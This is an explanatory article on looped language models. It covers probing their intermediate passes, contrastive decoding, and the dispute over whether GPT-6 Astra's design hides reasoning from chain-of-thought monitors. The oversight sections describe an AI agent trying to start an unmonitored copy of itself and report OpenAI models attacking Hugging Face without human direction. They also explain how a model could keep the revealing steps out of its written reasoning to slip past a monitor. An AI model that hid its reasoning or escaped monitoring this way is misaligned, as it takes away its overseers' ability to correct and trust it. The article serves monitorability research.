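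This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The team calculates that the cost is 30 to 45 times the benefit, but one is a distance between vectors and the other a difference between probabilities, so the ratio means little. In the four-pass model, the change in predictions falls only from 1.75 on the second pass to 1.32 on the third, then rises to 1.58 on the fourth. A stronger test would be to train a three-pass model on the same text with its passes run in sequence.

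A model that runs its passes in sequence doesn't have this mismatch, because each pass continues from the same token's vector. The Mini seems to work this way. In its speed estimates, Thinking Machines counts a separate read of the core's weights for each pass, whereas parallel passes could share a read. The variable-loop model's score on SWE-bench Verified also rises slightly from three passes to five instead of collapsing. The other experiments show that a sequential loop can still have diminishing returns, but these don't explain a fall below the unlooped model.

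### Three passes over half the layers

The strongest evidence for the Mini's layout concerns which layers to repeat. Huang and colleagues found that models reason better when they loop only the middle layers than when they loop the whole stack. Zeitoun and colleagues found that models predict text better with a long core and few passes than with a short core and many passes.

The case for a third pass is weaker. According to Schwethelm and colleagues' fit, it adds 28% of what a distinct copy of the core would add, while using as much compute. LoopCoder-v2's results would also count against a third pass, but only if they aren't caused by its parallel passes. None of these experiments compares two sequential passes with three in a large mixture-of-experts model, and the published scores for the variable-loop model don't include the two-pass setting.

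The same fit also supports the main argument against looping so much. With φ = 0.46, the Mini's 12 core layers count as about 20 distinct ones, so the model should predict text about as well as an unlooped model with 32 layers. By the earlier estimates, such a model would take up about 25GB instead of 20GB but use about a quarter less compute per token, with roughly 4 billion weight activations instead of 5.4 billion. This comparison is rough because the formula comes from small models without experts.

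The loop looks more useful for the work the Mini is meant to do. With the reading comprehension exponent of 0.71, the Mini would match an unlooped model with about 38 layers, which would take nearly 9GB more. On GSM8K and MATH500, Huang and colleagues' looped mixture-of-experts model did at least as well as a model with a distinct layer for every layer application. If coding agents benefit as much, the Mini could come close to matching an unlooped model with the full 48 layers.

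## What the intermediate passes contain, and how decoding can use them

Benchmark scores measure what extra passes are worth but don't show what happens during them. The simplest way to look inside is to take the vector after pass i, skip the remaining passes, and send it through the coda and the output matrix:

z_i = W × C(h_i)

Here, with normalization omitted, h_i is the vector after pass i, C is the coda, W is the output matrix and z_i holds one raw score for each word. The scores show which word the model would write if the loop ended after pass i. For example, given "The capital of Norway is", "a" might score highest after the first pass and "Oslo" after the third.

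This method is called the coda lens. The older logit lens also skips the coda and multiplies h_i directly by W. A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover one fact from the vector, even one that the output layers couldn't turn into a word. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the vector with one from a different prompt to see whether the answer changes.

An intermediate vector might hold an early guess at the next word or a partial result, such as the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1. The evidence is strong for early guesses but mixed for partial results.

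### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for partial results in Huginn. They gave it arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, told it to reply with only the answer, and read its vectors over 16 passes. If Huginn works through 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should rise in the ranking of likely words before 7 does.

The team averaged the rankings over 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly. The final answer and the partial result both climbed quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth pass. This could mean the model was revising its answer in light of the partial result, but the team didn't test that.

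The two lenses often gave different readings of the same vector. After the first layer of the core, the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification", while the logit lens gave mostly digits. After the fourth and last layer, the coda lens gave digits, while the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". A meaningless reading may therefore come from using the wrong lens.

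Lu and colleagues also tested Huginn on GSM8K's school maths problems without written reasoning:

| Passes | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 3.11 | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.93 | 4.70 | 4.93 | 4.62 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so going from 4 to 32 passes gave Huginn 24 more correct answers. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it scored 38.13% by the more lenient scoring rule, so its passes are a poor substitute for writing out the steps.

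However, Huginn is a poor model for this kind of search because it answered only 19% of the one-digit sums correctly, so it may have few hidden steps to find. Lu and colleagues also caution that hidden reasoning could be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect.

### A staircase of steps

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) uses a task on which every partial result is known. The prompt lists the links of a closed chain of 16 points in random order, and the model has to start at one point and follow a given number of links. The task is nearly the same as the earlier problem about the twenty debtors. The team trained small models from scratch to follow up to 15 links, without giving them the intermediate points.

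They then trained a probe for every layer and every step of the walk. In a looped model with four layers and eight passes, the first point became readable in an early pass, the next one a few layers later, and so on up to the answer. The team calls this pattern a staircase. The number of steps per pass depended on how many passes the model had. For walks of eight links, the results were:

| Layers × passes | Links followed per pass | Answer reached |
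|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | About one, in two of three training runs | By pass 12 |
| 4 × 8 | About one, in all three runs | By pass 8 |
| 8 × 4 | Several | In pass 4 |

An unlooped 32-layer model solved the task differently. On four-link walks, no intermediate point was readable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became readable between layers 26 and 30.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues also patched the vectors. Partway through a walk, they replaced the looped model's vectors with those from a prompt with the same links but a different starting point. If the model relies on these vectors, it should finish the other prompt's walk. In two training runs, it did so every time they made the swap after the second pass, and in a third run, every time they made it after the sixth.

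The looped model was also easier to train. At the highest of three learning rates, the 4 × 8 model solved the task in all five runs, while the 32-layer model, with eight times as many weights, never did. At the middle rate the 32-layer model succeeded in four of five runs, and at the lowest each model succeeded in only one. The unlooped model can therefore represent a solution, but training finds one under fewer conditions. Both models struggled with longer walks. On a chain of 32 points, the looped model learned walks of up to six links in one of three runs, and the unlooped model never learned walks longer than one link.

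### Do the findings conflict?

The Huginn study used lenses, while the permutation study also trained probes. A lens detects a partial result only if the output layers would turn it into a word, whereas a probe can find it in any form that a linear classifier can pick out. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, probes found every step of the four-link walks in most training runs, but the logit lens followed the whole walk in only one run for each number of passes tested. Lu and colleagues trained no probes on Huginn, so they could have missed steps that were there.

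*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) gives further evidence that a lens can fail to show intermediate facts while a model is combining them. Its 30-million-parameter model learned 2,000 invented facts and had to link them in chains of up to ten. When read through the output matrix, the intermediate facts did not appear at any pass, and the final answer appeared suddenly. On five-link questions, the correct answer's score typically went from 0.6 below that of the best wrong answer to 6.6 above it in a single pass, which made it more than 700 times as likely as the wrong answer. The correct answer first scored highest after one pass for the shortest chains and after four for the longest, so the model must have linked several facts per pass.

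Training probably matters too. Sesodia and colleagues trained their models with a fixed number of passes on a single task in which every step has a correct answer. Huginn was trained on general text with a random number of passes, and its training adjusted only the last eight, which did less to encourage a fixed schedule of steps. In DiscoLoop, another looped model that Lam-Muir cites, researchers could decode the intermediate fact in two-link questions. Lam-Muir also attributes the difference to training.

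The findings are therefore compatible. Looped models can work through a problem step by step and rely on the intermediate results, at least when they are small and trained on a suitable task, but nobody has shown that Huginn does this on ordinary questions. Training probes on Huginn's vectors and patching those vectors would test this more directly than either lens.

Researchers could run the same tests on Thinking Machines' variable-loop model, but they should read the vectors inside each pass as well as at the end. With three passes through 12 layers, the model would probably have to fit several steps of a long chain into each pass, as the 8 × 4 model did, and readings taken only between passes would miss some of those steps. Training a probe also requires labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, which would limit its use for overseeing a model whose hidden steps are unknown.

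### Contrasting an early pass with the last one

Early guesses are useful even if no partial results turn up. As a looped model runs, its prediction usually moves towards the right word, and the difference between an early pass and the last one shows the direction of that movement. Contrastive decoding pushes the prediction a little further the same way:

z′ = z_last + ω × (z_last − z_early)

where ω sets the strength of the push. At ω = 0, the model decodes as usual. The method needs no training. In its original form it compares a strong model with a separate weak one, but a looped model supplies both predictions itself.

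Suppose a model is choosing between three words after "The capital of Norway is", and ω is 0.5. The scores are invented:

| Word | Score, first pass | Score, last pass | New score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 49% | 40% |
| Oslo | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.35 | 44% | 56% |
| Stockholm | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.25 | 7% | 4% |

"Bergen" is narrowly ahead after the last pass, but its score hasn't changed since the first pass, while the score for "Oslo" has risen by 0.9. Adding half of each change puts "Oslo" in front. If "Bergen" had been far ahead, it would have stayed ahead after the same adjustment, so the method mainly affects close decisions. It also fails when the passes have moved the prediction towards a wrong word.

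### Two methods named LoopCD

Two groups published versions of this method in 2026, both called LoopCD. Yu, So and Park of POSTECH, a university in South Korea, présent theirs in the same paper as the early-stopping experiment described earlier. Liu, Zheng and colleagues at Apple present theirs in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*.

Yu and colleagues write the score as

score = log p_last − λ × log p_early

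If the model always picks the top word, this gives the same ranking as the formula above with ω = λ / (1 − λ), so their strongest setting, λ = 0.3, corresponds to ω = 0.43. They consider only words with at least a tenth of the leading word's probability after the last pass. Without this rule, a very unlikely word could be chosen because the early pass gave it an even lower probability.

Apple's version can adjust the strength for each token:

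ω = ω_max × (1 − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities after the last pass. In the example, they differ by about 5 percentage points, so the push is at 95% of its maximum. If one word had 97% and the next 1%, it would be at 4%.

Liu and colleagues also have a cheaper variant that combines the vectors before the coda:

h′ = h_last + ω × (h_last − h_early)

The coda and output matrix then run only once, as in ordinary decoding. The version that compares scores has to run them a second time, on the early vector.

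The table gives some results from both papers, in percent. "Scores" and "vectors" show where each version makes the contrast.

| Model and test | Ordinary decoding | With LoopCD | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 33.2 | 36.6 | Yu and colleagues, scores |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 24.4 | 30.5 | Yu and colleagues, scores |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 23.2 | 28.7 | Liu and colleagues, scores |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 22.6 | 31.7 | Liu and colleagues, vectors |
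| Ouro 1.4B, GSM8K | 78.7 | 81.1 | Yu and colleagues, scores |
| Ouro 1.4B, HumanEval | 69.5 | 74.4 | Yu and colleagues, scores |
| Ouro 1.4B, HumanEval | 69.5 | 72.6 | Liu and colleagues, scores |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 61.9 | 73.3 | Liu and colleagues, scores |

The AIME gain is the largest but comes from only 30 competition problems. The model tried each one 16 times, and its correct attempts rose from 297 to 352 out of 480. Huginn's nine-point gain on HumanEval amounts to 15 of the 164 coding problems. Yu and colleagues report the best of several settings, so their gains are probably a little larger than a user would see.

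On seven multiple-choice tests, Apple's score-based version raised every model's average, but only by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Some individual results got worse. For example, Ouro 1.4B lost 2.5 points on WinoGrande with the adjustable strength. According to a summary on the Korean PyTorch community's forum, the appendix to Apple's paper also reports lower maths scores for Looped-Qwen3, an ordinary model that repeats some of its middle layers without having been trained to.

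### Why the contrast helps

Both papers found that the gains come from a minority of decisions. Liu and colleagues sorted the science questions in ARC-Challenge by how close the model's two best answers were. The contrast added between 6.4 and 13.3 points, depending on the model, on the fifth of questions where the two answers were closest, and at most 0.4 points on the fifth where they were furthest apart.

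In Huginn's written maths, Yu and colleagues identified "hard" tokens, on which the model becomes confident in an early pass but later wavers. These make up 10 to 15% of the text and are often numbers, arithmetic signs or words such as "So". Using the contrast only on hard tokens gained 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 when it was used on all tokens. When the team instead made the weak prediction by adding random noise to the final vector, Huginn's GSM8K score was almost unchanged, at 33.4%, so the early pass must supply useful information that noise doesn't.

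The first pass worked best for Apple's score-based version on multiple-choice questions. Yu and colleagues got their best GSM8K result on Huginn with the eighth of 32 passes, but they list no pass earlier than the fourth, so the first might work better. Late passes are of little use in either paper because the prediction has nearly settled by then. Huginn's highest-scoring answer on ARC-Challenge differs from its final one on 51% of questions after the first pass, and on only 7% after the sixteenth.

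The right strength depends on the task. Liu and colleagues found that ω = 0.5 works well for multiple-choice questions, but for written answers a fixed strength should be only 0.2 to 0.3, because small changes accumulate as the text grows.

The contrast can also replace some passes. On the multiple-choice tests, Huginn, Looped-Qwen3 and Apple's versions of Parcae did at least as well using the contrast with half their passes as they did using ordinary decoding with all their passes. This reduced the calculated computation by 22.5 to 48.2%. The team didn't measure the time saved, which could be a smaller percentage.

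### The trial on Inkling 2 Mini

In a trial, contrastive decoding reportedly raised Inkling 2 Mini's score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, from −9.0 to −3.4. The trial used the score-based form, so each token needed an extra run through the coda and the output matrix.

That run takes more compute in the Mini than in Huginn, whose coda has only two layers. By the earlier estimates, the Mini's six coda layers use 0.5 billion weights per token, and its output matrix uses about as many. The extra run therefore adds about a billion weight activations per token to the usual 5.4 billion, as many as a fourth pass through the core would. Using the contrast and dropping the third pass would therefore take almost as much compute as running all three passes without the contrast. Combining the vectors before the coda would avoid the extra run, but the trial didn't use that variant.

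In agentic coding, the trial applied the contrast only to text outside the thinking blocks, in which the model writes its reasoning before it answers or acts. This limits the risk that small changes build up over a long chain of thought. But the large maths gains in the two LoopCD papers came from using the contrast during written reasoning, and the trial does not show whether it would help the Mini there.

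The rise on AA-Omniscience is surprising because Thinking Machines found that extra passes don't improve the variable-loop model's score on this test. The scoring method may explain the rise. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer counts as zero, with the total scaled so that a perfect score is 100. The Mini could have gained its 5.6 points by correcting its answers to 2.8% of the test's questions. It could also have gained them without recalling any more facts, by declining to answer questions it previously got wrong, if these made up 5.6% of the test. The published result doesn't separate right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so we can't tell whether the Mini became more knowledgeable or more cautious.

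## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over unwritten reasoning

A public argument about the safety of looped models began about eleven weeks before Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra model uses recurrent depth in a design similar to Huginn's. OpenAI oversees its models partly by reading their chains of thought. Safety researchers worried that a loop would let Astra do more of its reasoning between tokens, where nobody can read it.

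### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September without officially confirming the loop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the article in a statement that Raschka quotes at length. Pachocki wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki doesn't mention looping, and Raschka points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the statement. Raschka still thinks a loop is highly likely.

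One press account, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …* (Kahn, 2026), goes further. It reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that the company used looping. But the online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* attributes the claim about limited use to The Information's article.

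OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, doesn't mention looping in its sections on training and monitorability. OpenAI revised the card three times in September, but none of the listed changes concerns the architecture.

The card does confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads the tested model's chain of thought and answers questions about what that model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. This monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol, mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and sometimes almost none.

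Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told the models to follow formatting rules there, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor with access to both its actions and its reasoning.

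The UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's no-CoT time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time without writing a chain of thought. The results suggest that Astra's horizon in maths is about ten times that of earlier OpenAI models, though the test problems may have leaked into its training data. The online analysis *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates the horizon at 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes its author expected from Astra's general ability.

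### Did a loop cause the change?

Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that the drop in Astra's monitorability was a by-product of its greater intelligence and not of "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI also told Axios that it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

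The system card gives some evidence for this view. Astra's control over its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, when a model's architecture normally stays the same, so a loop can't be the whole explanation. But Astra's ability to work without written reasoning increased along with that control, and extra depth could contribute to this ability.

Raschka sees nothing unusual in a stronger model writing less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens to reach a similar score, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing.

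*Astra is hard to monitor* argues the opposite, that the drop is too large for greater ability alone to explain. It also cites OpenAI's research from March, which found that reinforcement learning makes models worse at controlling their chains of thought. The article names recurrent depth as a possible cause, along with the many descriptions in recent training text of how labs monitor their models. The argument gives a reason to look for a cause besides greater ability, but it doesn't show that the loop is that cause.

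Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that Pachocki's comparison is consistent with a large increase in depth. OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, and perhaps somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks greater depth could be a significant part of it.

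OpenAI could test this by comparing versions of one model that differ only in depth. Thinking Machines later made such a comparison with its variable-loop model.

### Why unwritten steps matter for oversight

Monitoring relies on the assumption that a model has to write down some of its steps when a problem is hard enough. Suppose an AI agent is trying to start an unmonitored copy of itself. It has to find out how the company's servers work, choose a method, notice what could go wrong and change the plan. If it can do only a few of these steps between one token and the next, some of the plan should appear in the text.

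In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction, and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading them was one of the only ways to do so.

Loops weaken the assumption by allowing more steps per token, but they don't remove the chain of thought. Huginn, Ouro and the Mini can all write out their reasoning one token at a time, with a longer calculation behind each token. Kahn's article wrongly describes the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language. The disagreement is about how much longer the calculation behind each token can get before the text stops being useful.

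### How to count opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a measure for this. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through anything a person can read. The team, from Google DeepMind, counts it in three steps:

1. Mark the readable points in the calculation. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
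2. Break everything between them into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that don't depend on one another can run at the same time.
3. Find the longest chain of operations between two readable points.

Adding n numbers in pairs, as in the earlier example, has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. Multiplying four inputs by their weights and adding the products has a depth of three, one for the multiplications and two for the sum.

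Rearranging a calculation might shorten its longest chain. The formal definition therefore uses the shallowest arrangement of reasonable size that gives the same outputs. Finding that arrangement is usually impractical, so published figures are upper limits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Redwood uses slightly different rules and gets 1,954 for the same small Gemma model. Two depths are therefore comparable only if they come from the same method, and Redwood recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's. Its approximate formula for an ordinary transformer is

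depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where d is the length of the running vector, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the Mini's vectors have 4,096 numbers, which is only an assumption, each layer adds 4 × 12 + 20 + 17 = 85 at the full context of one million tokens. Running the Mini's 24 layers once would give a depth of 2,040, and running them with the loop gives 4,080. Both figures are rough because the formula assumes an ordinary feed-forward step and attention to the whole context in every layer.

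For models with layers of similar design, counting layer applications gives nearly the same comparison and needs no assumption about vector length:

| Model | Calculation | Layer applications without readable text |
|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, no loop | 24 × 1 | 24 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 | 48 |
| Variable-loop model, 5 passes | 6 + 5 × 12 + 6 | 72 |
| Variable-loop model, 10 passes | 6 + 10 × 12 + 6 | 132 |
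| 24 layers, final vector fed back in for 1,000 steps | 24 × 1,000 | 24,000 |

Three passes through the looped layers only double the Mini's depth, because the other half of its layers run once. That depth isn't unusual for a model without looped layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, has 61 layers.

Redwood's count adds 12,200 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth for a small normalization procedure that the model repeats many times, although the procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition of depth. Depth limits how long a hidden calculation can be, but it doesn't measure how much useful reasoning a model does within that limit.

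### Why a fixed number of passes sets a limit

If each of the Mini's passes has its own key-value cache, attention never carries a result from a later layer application to an earlier one. A hidden calculation can then be at most 48 layer applications long, even if it spans several tokens.

This limit hardly changes with the length of the text. Attention sums more numbers when the text is longer, but going from 1,000 tokens to a million adds only about ten operations to the depth of each attention step.

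A model that carries a hidden state from one token to the next has no such limit. One example is the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that Raschka describes. It mixes the top layer's output for one token into the bottom layer's input for the next. After 1,000 tokens, the hidden calculation in a 24-layer model could be 24,000 layer applications long. The model still writes text, but its reasoning no longer has to pass through that text.

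If the Mini's first pass read the last pass's cache, its hidden calculation would also have no limit and could reach about 24,000 layer applications after 1,000 tokens.

### The case for concern

Many of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the example it sets. If OpenAI uses a loop, competitors may copy it and add more passes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with technical specifications. Before Pachocki's statement, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

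Adding passes is easier than adding layers. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train and store more weights, while running more passes in a looped model may only require changing a setting. Users of Huginn and the variable-loop model can already choose the number of passes.

A doubling is also large compared with the normal rate of change. Redwood estimates that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of active parameters. Combined with the usual advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text, this means that depth grows with the eighth root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, then

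5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22

so depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. A lab that doubles a frontier model's depth with a loop gets several years of this growth at once.

A model may also need less hidden reasoning to cause harm than it seems. OpenAI suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that don't require a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that written notes can help a harmful plan without revealing it. Someone plotting a revolution could keep the plot in their head and write only train times in a notebook that the police read. A model could likewise write the harmless parts of a calculation and leave only the revealing steps unwritten. A modest increase in depth could then matter even if most of the model's reasoning remained visible.

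Strong models may already be able to reason without writing much. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). His observation is a reason to worry about unwritten reasoning in general, whether or not a loop made it possible.

### The case against

The simplest reply is that ordinary layers also do computation that isn't written out. Raschka argues that reusing a layer adds computation before the next token, but so does making the model larger. A 48-layer model with separate weights could reproduce the Mini exactly by storing three copies of the core. Anyone who accepts an ordinary 48-layer model therefore can't reject the Mini for its depth alone.

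This reply is convincing about the limit, but two models with the same limit may not use it equally well. In the experiments described earlier, small looped models learned to follow chains of links under training conditions where equally deep ordinary models failed. A loop could therefore increase how much hidden reasoning a model does in practice without raising the limit. Nobody has shown this for a large general-purpose model.

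There may also be a practical limit to the number of passes. Ouro got worse when it ran more passes than it had used in its later training, and most of the variable-loop model's scores had levelled off after three. If this pattern holds for larger models, developers will have little reason to build models with hundreds of passes. But the variable-loop model kept improving on serial reasoning, so it would be risky to rely on this limit, because overseers worry about long chains of dependent steps.

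Some researchers who have worked with Huginn argue that a looped model may be easier to interpret than an ordinary model of the same depth. If a model trains with varying numbers of passes, its coda learns to turn the vector into words after any pass. An overseer could log these early outputs and give them to a monitor along with the chain of thought.

Readings after the first and second passes through the Mini's loop would divide its 48 layer applications into stretches of 18, 12 and 18. If the readings were as good as text, the longest unreadable stretch would be 18 layer applications, compared with 24 in a 24-layer model without a loop.

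Readings of the vector between passes are unlikely to be good enough to justify a lower depth figure. Each one gives a guess at the next word, not an explanation, and attempts to decode Huginn's intermediate steps had mixed results. The vector can also carry information to the next pass that the reading doesn't show. In an ordinary model, by contrast, only the written token returns to the bottom layer. Redwood's rules therefore don't count vectors between passes as readable, even if a lab can decode some of their content. The readings could still help a monitor.

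The case against concern is stronger for the Mini because it is small, runs a fixed number of passes, and has a depth within the range of ordinary models. A frontier lab that can raise the number of passes without telling anyone gives more reason for concern.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Outsiders can't count the layers of a secret model, so the argument about Astra depends largely on OpenAI's word. A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what AI companies should disclose. It has three parts:

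- **Architecture.** Companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, and an outside evaluator verifies the figures. The evaluator could interview staff instead of seeing the designs, as long as employees also have a way to report false statements. Companies should also say whether their AI agents exchange hidden states with one another.
- **Evidence.** Companies publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts check the full results and run their own experiments, for example every six months.
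- **Policy.** Companies publish which designs they think could damage monitorability, what evidence would show that such a design is safe, and how they weigh monitorability against performance.

The first two parts cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood includes prototypes because a design is easier to abandon early than after years of development.

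To gather evidence, Redwood suggests giving a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then measuring how often it completes the harmful task without a monitor noticing. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then train it to evade the monitor. Without that training, a model could look easy to monitor only because it had made little effort to evade detection.

A 2025 paper that Pachocki co-wrote had already asked developers to measure and report monitorability, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The EU's code of practice calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office, while Redwood wants much of the information to be public.

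### What Thinking Machines' disclosures would satisfy

The Mini almost certainly falls outside the proposal, because it scores well below even a small current model such as GPT-6 Luna. It is still a useful test of what an open release can provide.

The release largely satisfies the first part for the Mini. The lab has disclosed the number of passes, and anyone can check the layout and the cache arrangement in the code and weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have published a program that takes seconds to calculate an upper limit on depth. It uses the programming framework JAX, so an outsider who rewrites the Mini in JAX could produce a figure without the lab's help. The program's results for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than those the team calculated by hand.

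However, the weights contain no information about the lab's unreleased models. The lab trained the Mini on data from a larger internal Inkling model, and the published accounts don't specify whether that model has a loop. Redwood recommends that companies disclose when they train a model on the output of a much deeper one, because the shallower model could pick up skills it would not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. There is no evidence that this happened to the Mini, but the lab could rule out one way it might have happened by publishing the larger model's depth.

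Thinking Machines has made some progress on the second part by testing how the number of passes affects monitoring and releasing the weights of the variable-loop model it used. Outside researchers can repeat those tests and train the model to evade a monitor, which they can't do with Astra, but someone still has to carry out an independent review.

The third part requires a commitment from Thinking Machines, which model weights cannot provide. The lab would have to state how many passes it is willing to use in future models, whether it would let hidden states carry over from token to token, and what test results would make it stop. Even then, the policy would bind only the lab. Anyone who downloads the variable-loop model can raise the number of passes, and anyone who can edit the Mini's code can try to do the same with that model.

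## Thinking Machines' tests of whether looping hides reasoning

To test whether looping hides reasoning, Thinking Machines ran the variable-loop model with different numbers of passes and compared its abilities and its written output. With more passes, the model solved longer problems without writing anything, which confirms that extra passes let it do more unwritten reasoning. Its chain of thought got shorter but stayed legible, and its sabotage in agentic tests showed no upward trend. These last two results are mildly reassuring, but each could have a benign or a more worrying explanation.

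### One set of weights at several depths

How easily an overseer can follow a model depends heavily on how the model has learned to write. Comparing a looped model with another developer's unlooped model therefore mixes the effect of the loop with differences in training text, reinforcement learning and style. The variable-loop model uses the same weights however many passes it makes, so any change in its text must come from the number of passes or from chance. According to Local Model Watch, users can also set the model's reasoning effort, which normally affects how much a model writes. Anyone repeating the tests should hold that setting fixed.

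As with the benchmark scores, gains measured from the weak one-pass setting in these tests probably overstate what a loop adds to an ordinary model. The tests also cover only changes to the depth of a finished model. A model trained with ten passes from the start might leave out steps that the variable-loop model, trained with at most five, still writes down.

### Fitting a time horizon

The no-CoT time horizon adapts a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where length is the time a person would need. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) applied the method to easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately.

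The method needs a human completion time for every problem and a record of which problems the model got right. A program then fits a curve to the results:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to solve a problem, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as problems get longer. The program finds the h and b that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

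The table shows what the lab's two horizons would mean if b were 1. That value is only an illustration.

| Time a person needs | Success at 1 pass (h = 16 seconds) | Success at 3 passes (h = 37 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 73% | 90% |
| 16 seconds | 50% | 77% |
| 37 seconds | 23% | 50% |
| 2 minutes | 5% | 15% |

So a horizon 2.3 times as long doesn't mean 2.3 times as many right answers. In this example, the model gains 17 points on the shortest problems and 27 on those that take a person 16 or 37 seconds.

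The human times are often the least reliable part of such a measurement. Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long the median participant in the AIME, an American school maths competition, would take on each problem. If every estimate in a set is double the true time, both horizons double and their ratio stays the same. If only the estimates for hard problems are too long, the ratio is too large as well. The lab's 2.3-fold increase is therefore probably more reliable than either figure in seconds. The 37 seconds also shouldn't be compared directly with the 30-minute estimate for GPT-6 Astra unless both are based on the same problems and human times.

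### What the rise from 16 to 37 seconds is worth

This gain can be compared with what ordinary models gain from more parameters or layers. The forum post *Tentative claim* quotes a paper on no-CoT time horizons that fitted a trend to 35 open-weight models. In that trend, doubling the horizon took 4.2 times as many total parameters, or 1.3 times as many layers.

Going from 16 to 37 seconds is 1.2 doublings, so the equivalent growth in parameters is

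4.2^1.2 ≈ 5.7

On this trend, two extra passes lengthened the horizon as much as going from 26 billion parameters to about 150 billion, without adding any weights. That comparison overstates the loop's benefit because the model is weak when run with one pass. If an ordinary 24-layer model with the same number of parameters had a horizon of 25 seconds, the loop would account for an increase of about 50%, equivalent to having 2.3 times as many parameters.

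Larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones, so 4.2 times the parameters and 1.3 times the layers probably describe the same growth. The layer figure can easily mislead, because adding layers alone, or repeating them, might have much less effect.

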